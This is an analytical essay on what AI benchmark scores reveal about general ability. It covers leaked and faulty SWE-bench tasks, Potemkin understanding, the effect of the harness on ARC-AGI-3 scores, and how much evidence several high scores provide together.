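Psychologists can test thousands of people who grew up in different families and went to different schools. AI models are much less independent of one another. Kearns's 4,395 models share 64 basic designs, and Maimon and colleagues' 60 models come from 24 families. Developers also train models on much of the same web text, use similar methods, and sometimes train one model to imitate another. Correlations between the models' scores might therefore reflect these shared origins rather than how abilities are generally related.

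The correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of models tested. If a sample includes both very weak and very strong models, the strong ones will score higher on nearly all the benchmarks, and the correlations will be high. Among a few leading models of similar strength, scores on the same benchmarks might be barely correlated.

Developers also try to make their models good at many things at once, because customers want this. Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on each one separately. He notes that benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Hotels resemble the contingent world. A hotel with comfortable rooms usually has a good restaurant because owners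 with money spend it on both, but improving the rooms doesn't improve the food.

Burnham thinks that Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Experiments that change the training are better evidence than correlations between finished models, and they suggest that capability is partly general. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training a model in one domain usually improved its performance in mathematics, programming and science, but helped much less with logic puzzles and reading tables.

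Burnham suggests testing models on unusual tasks to see whether general capability predicts the results. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. He also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the available benchmarks an unrepresentative sample of tasks.

Even if models did differ along a single dimension, this would only describe how they differ from one another, as with people. It wouldn't show that any one of them works by a single mechanism.

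### Prediction without a common cause

Dhar and colleagues use the term "realism" for the assumption that success on benchmarks comes from an underlying quality. They argue that researchers can measure how general a model is without assuming this, and they propose measuring average performance over many tasks rather than intelligence.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One designs for all three sports and succeeds. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and her robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. But Dhar and colleagues assume this failure rather than demonstrate it. They allow the underlying quality to consist of several numbers, and three numbers, one for each sport, would be enough to describe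 how well any robot plays.

Dhar and colleagues also found that models which do better on Chollet's ARC puzzles aren't always the ones people prefer on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). This is a good reason not to judge a model's general usefulness by ARC alone. But many tests together can measure a general quality well even if one of them measures it poorly.

We also can't use an average to compare two models that took different tests, or to predict how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken. To do either, we have to assume something about how performance on one task relates to performance on another. Ho and colleagues make a very simple assumption of this kind. They acknowledge that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities, and they defend the assumption by how well it works. This seems reasonable, since a number can be useful for prediction even if it doesn't represent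 the cause of what it predicts.

Such predictions are reliable only while models earn their scores in the usual way. If a developer trained a model heavily on a few of the benchmarks in the index, the model's score would overstate its ability on other tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and also says that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

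Ho and colleagues checked whether models seemed more capable on benchmarks whose results leading developers had published than on other benchmarks. The average difference was 0.12 on their scale, compared with a gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and it could easily have been due to chance. That is mildly reassuring about the index as a whole, though the difference could still be large for a particular model.

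The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would roughly double its weight without changing any questions or answers. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A high score therefore predicts success on benchmarks like those included better than success at, say, running an office.

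The cause of the correlations may not matter much to someone choosing a model, provided that her tasks resemble those in the index. It matters a lot to a developer. In Burnham's deep world, training a model better in mathematics would also make it better at writing contracts and reading X-rays. In the contingent world, the developer would have to train each of these skills separately.

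## What a high score on one benchmark shows

When a company releases an AI model, it often publishes one very impressive score, and readers take it as a sign of something broader. Their reasoning usually runs like this:

1. The system scored high on the test.
2. People need a general ability, such as reasoning, to score high on it.
3. So the system has that ability.

A high score on a benchmark doesn't by itself show that a system has the ability people use to do well on it. Anyone who can multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head must have an unusual memory for digits and great powers of concentration, but a pocket calculator gets the answer without any ability to concentrate. The inference from score to ability assumes that nothing could score high without that ability, and that the system really solved the problems.

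### Leaked answers and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark of 500 real problems that programmers reported and fixed in twelve open-source projects. A model gets the problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the problem itself. It succeeds if its code passes automated tests that it can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In one, the hidden tests require a specific function name that the bug report never mentions. In another, the bug report describes one defect, but the tests check that three are fixed.

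These faults make models look worse than they are, but leaked answers make them look better. The problems and their solutions are on the public web, which developers use to train models. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or repairs from memory. Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification code. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting that the problem description didn't clearly call for, but the model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had such a setting.

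The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit. Gains beyond about 84% would be evidence of guessing or remembering what the tests required, rather than of more skill at programming. A later model that scored 95% would have to pass at least 57 of the 82 faulty problems this way.

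OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, and later audited it. Leading models' scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Many of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, but some have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. If the estimate is right, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, and the score doesn't show how many of those repairs were correct.

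Kearns suggests that many benchmarks together can estimate an ability well even if each has problems, because of the law of large numbers. This works for errors that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. But leaked answers nearly always raise scores, so the average of twenty leaked benchmarks will also be too high.

### Tests that work for people

Even a test with sound questions and no leaked answers may be better suited to testing people than machines, partly because of practice. If someone has improved at pattern puzzles by doing them every evening, an examiner who knows this can allow for it. But outsiders rarely know how many problems of the same form a developer used in training, and the number may be far larger than anyone could work through in a lifetime.

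Another reason is that machines can misunderstand things in ways people don't. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) develop this point in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named after the sham villages that Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. An examiner can test a pupil's grasp of a concept with a few questions because there are only so many ways in which pupils get it wrong. Let $f^*$ be the correct way of applying the concept to every possible case, and let $F_h$ be the set of all the ways in which people apply it, including the mistaken ones. A set of questions $S$ is then a good test for people if

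$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

Any person who answers the questions in $S$ correctly would also apply the concept correctly everywhere else. But a model's way of applying the concept may lie outside $F_h$, in which case the model can answer every question in $S$ correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere.

To find out whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they misjudged whether something was an example of it more than a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. One model correctly explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't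 rhyme.

People can also recite rules they can't apply, as Ryle's stupid chess player did, so the contrast with people may be less sharp than the paper suggests. The models are also old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. But the logical point doesn't depend on how often the mistakes happen. Experience with pupils gives teachers good reason to think that a short examination works for pupils, but not much reason to think that it works for machines. Few examiners would check whether changing the names in an arithmetic problem affects a pupil's answer, but Kearns cites several studies in which that change, or rewording a question, changed models' scores a great deal.

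Benchmark designers often do little to show that their tests measure what they are supposed to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, found that only 16% of the articles used statistical tests to compare models. Many set out to measure qualities, such as reasoning, that researchers disagree about how to define. A test can measure something well even if nobody has checked, but someone who draws conclusions about reasoning from a "reasoning" benchmark is often relying on its name.

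### Three kinds of puzzle

The ARC-AGI tests ought to support the inference better, because Chollet designed the original to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Memorised answers shouldn't help, since every task has a different rule.

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples. Each example might show several shapes in one grid and only the largest in the next. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but uses harder rules, often in combination. A grid might include a key that shows which colour goes with each number of holes, and the test-taker must count the holes in every other shape and recolour it to match.

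ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games that come without instructions. In one, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to find out by trial what the controls do, how the guards behave and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. People can solve all of the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones.

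In May 2025, 3.0% was a leading score on ARC-AGI-2. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 95.0%, a figure from the company's own table that ARC Prize's *Results* also gives. The same page lists these scores, all from 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
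| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

In July, GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-2 was high, and slightly above Claude Opus 5's. But the games suggested that GPT-5.6 had neither a general ability to learn new tasks nor an advantage over Claude Opus 5 in learning them. Solving a puzzle with all the clues in view may be quite different from finding the clues by acting, though part of the gap between the puzzle and game results had another cause.

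A much smaller system shows even more clearly how little a high score may imply. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model that the company's researchers trained from scratch in a few hours, using only ARC puzzles. They added recoloured or rotated copies of the puzzles and gave the model each square's position. For each new puzzle, the model answered several rotated and recoloured versions, and the system chose the answers that were most consistent across them. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with two attempts at each.

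This is the company's own figure, but it is plausible. The model's vocabulary is only ten colours and four layout marks, so it can't read a sentence or do a tax return. A person who solved three quarters of these puzzles could almost certainly do both. The test did require the model to apply rules it had never seen, and the same method solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. But the score shows only that Cognizant's researchers had made the model good at learning new rules for coloured grids.

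### The same model with two scores

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC-AGI-3, it sends the model a description of the screen and passes the model's moves to the game. It also determines how much of the earlier play the model can see before each move.

OpenAI looked into this after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games, and reported the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and deleted the oldest part of the record of play when it became too long. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn from a list of recent moves and some brief notes. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The same model's score on the public games then rose from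 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September and published both results on the same day. With the standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model selects to carry forward, Astra scored 62.7%. With a harness that used OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations, it scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with these features even when its reasoning was turned off. That is 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

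A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on both the model and its harness, so a score, high or low, may not show whether the model itself has an ability. Suppose Nora had to play a chess tournament in which she forgot all her thoughts after each move, except for what she had written on a notepad. She would probably lose to players she normally beats, and her results would be a poor measure of her chess ability because they would also depend on her notes.

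Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July experiment by saying that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason to rank models with it. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so OpenAI's features make the comparison with people fairer. Customers also get these features when they use OpenAI's products.

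But TNW's title goes too far. Neither harness contains any knowledge of the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings, though on the public games rather than the ones ARC Prize used for its official scores. With the standard harness, the official score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, as TNW admits it did, is misleading because it mixes the effect of a better model with that of a better memory.

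Several other models have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that scores on the games may come from either kind of harness. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% matches its result with OpenAI's features, so the other scores may well come from similar setups.

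### Why full marks don't show general intelligence

ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't claim that Astra has this ability, and when it launched the games it said that a perfect score would not prove it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Ordinary life is seldom like that, and people can't replay a situation to find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

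The choice of tasks also limits what a high score shows. The designers looked for tasks that people find manageable and AI systems don't. A system that fails such a task under fair conditions lacks something that people have. Once it passes, the designers know only that this particular difference has gone, and they have to look for others.

ARC Prize is already considering what its next benchmark should test, including open-ended innovation. This doesn't show that it will keep finding reasons to deny that machines are generally intelligent, however well they do. Replacing a test that every leading model passes is sensible even if some of those models are generally intelligent, because a test on which they all score nearly 100% can't distinguish between them. Dhar and colleagues give another reason to replace tests when they criticise "stability", the assumption that a fixed set of tasks will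 continue to represent intelligence. Developers can learn the peculiarities of any fixed set.

### Many high scores at once

The best case for generality draws on results from several benchmarks. OpenAI reports that Astra also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematical problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports, from the company's figures, that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did better on several tests of office work. It scored 6.2 points higher than Astra on long assignments in consulting, finance and design, and passed more than twice as many legal assignments as Claude Fable 5.2. The Cognizant model couldn't attempt any of these tests.

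A simple calculation shows how much such results should count. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that a system has a broad ability and that its developers have trained it separately for each kind of test. A system with the broad ability would do well on a new benchmark 90% of the time. A separately trained one would do well 60% of the time, because developers prepare for most of the popular kinds. Each high score then multiplies the odds in favour of a broad ability by

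$$\frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5$$

After one high score, the odds are 3 to 2. After five, they are $1.5^5$ to 1, or about 7.6 to 1. So one score is weak evidence, but several together can be fairly strong.

The calculation treats the five results as independent, which they probably aren't. If all five benchmarks resemble material that the developers used in training, the fifth success adds much less evidence than the first. Now suppose nobody could have prepared for a sixth benchmark, so the separately trained system would do well on it only 10% of the time. A single high score on it would multiply the odds by 9, more than the first five results did together.

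How quickly Astra learned the games is also evidence of a broad ability. With OpenAI's features, on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed that level, and on average it needed about half as many. It kept track of each game in a compact notation it had devised. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls Astra's performance a "meaningful step change", partly because the model learns so efficiently. Supporting the aptitude view requires this kind of evidence, and hardly any of the experiments on brain training or schooling provided it. Before the launch, ARC Prize, which designed the benchmark, had expected machines to go on needing more actions than people.

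Still, the count covers only actions taken within a game. Chollet's formula would also account for what Astra knew before the game began. Its developers could have trained it on the 25 public games or on thousands of similar games they made themselves. The human participants also had years of experience with games and buttons, but not with practice games like these.

### Engineering without a good paper

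Kirgis and colleagues ran a test less like an exam in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026). They gave research questions from two papers to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An agent is a model that can carry out a long series of actions, such as writing and running programs. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

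These agents might have earned excellent scores on a benchmark of research engineering. Research also requires deciding which experiment is worth running and whether its results mean anything, which is closer to what Hasselberger and Lott call engaging intelligently in an activity. On the activity view, engineering and research are different activities, and the agents were good at engineering.

Two cases are a very small sample, and scientists reject many papers by people too. The original authors may also have been hard to please, since they knew the questions well and had their own ideas about how to answer them. The agents ran on models older than Astra, which might do better. So the study doesn't show that AI systems can't do research, but it is an example of impressive technical work that fell short as research.

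### Better evidence

A high score would be stronger evidence of general ability if the test included kinds of task that the developers could not have anticipated. Keeping the questions secret isn't enough, because developers can still train a model on questions of the same form. Independent designers could invent several unrelated kinds of task after a model's training had ended, use each kind once and then publish it. New commercial games already provide a rough version of this. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. However, the first Slay the Spire had been popular for years, and the training data probably included a great deal about it.

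Researchers could also publish learning curves, which show how performance improves with experience. These would distinguish systems like Quick and Slow, which reach the same level after very different amounts of practice. A curve for one game would still be weak evidence about learning in general. But if Quick also needed little practice to master an unfamiliar filing system or a new kind of laboratory equipment, its success would be much harder to attribute to preparation.

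Someone who wants to know whether a system can do a particular job should watch it do that job. For programming, this means checking whether a program's maintainers accept the system's repairs and are still happy with them six months later. Automatic tests are quicker, but they check only what their authors thought of. In *AI #197*, a newsletter about AI, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra "has the intelligence" but has become less useful in many ways, and that he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression, and others may disagree. But a firm choosing between the two models could learn more from a month's trial on its own contracts and spreadsheets than from GPT-6.2's full marks on the ARC-AGI-3 games.
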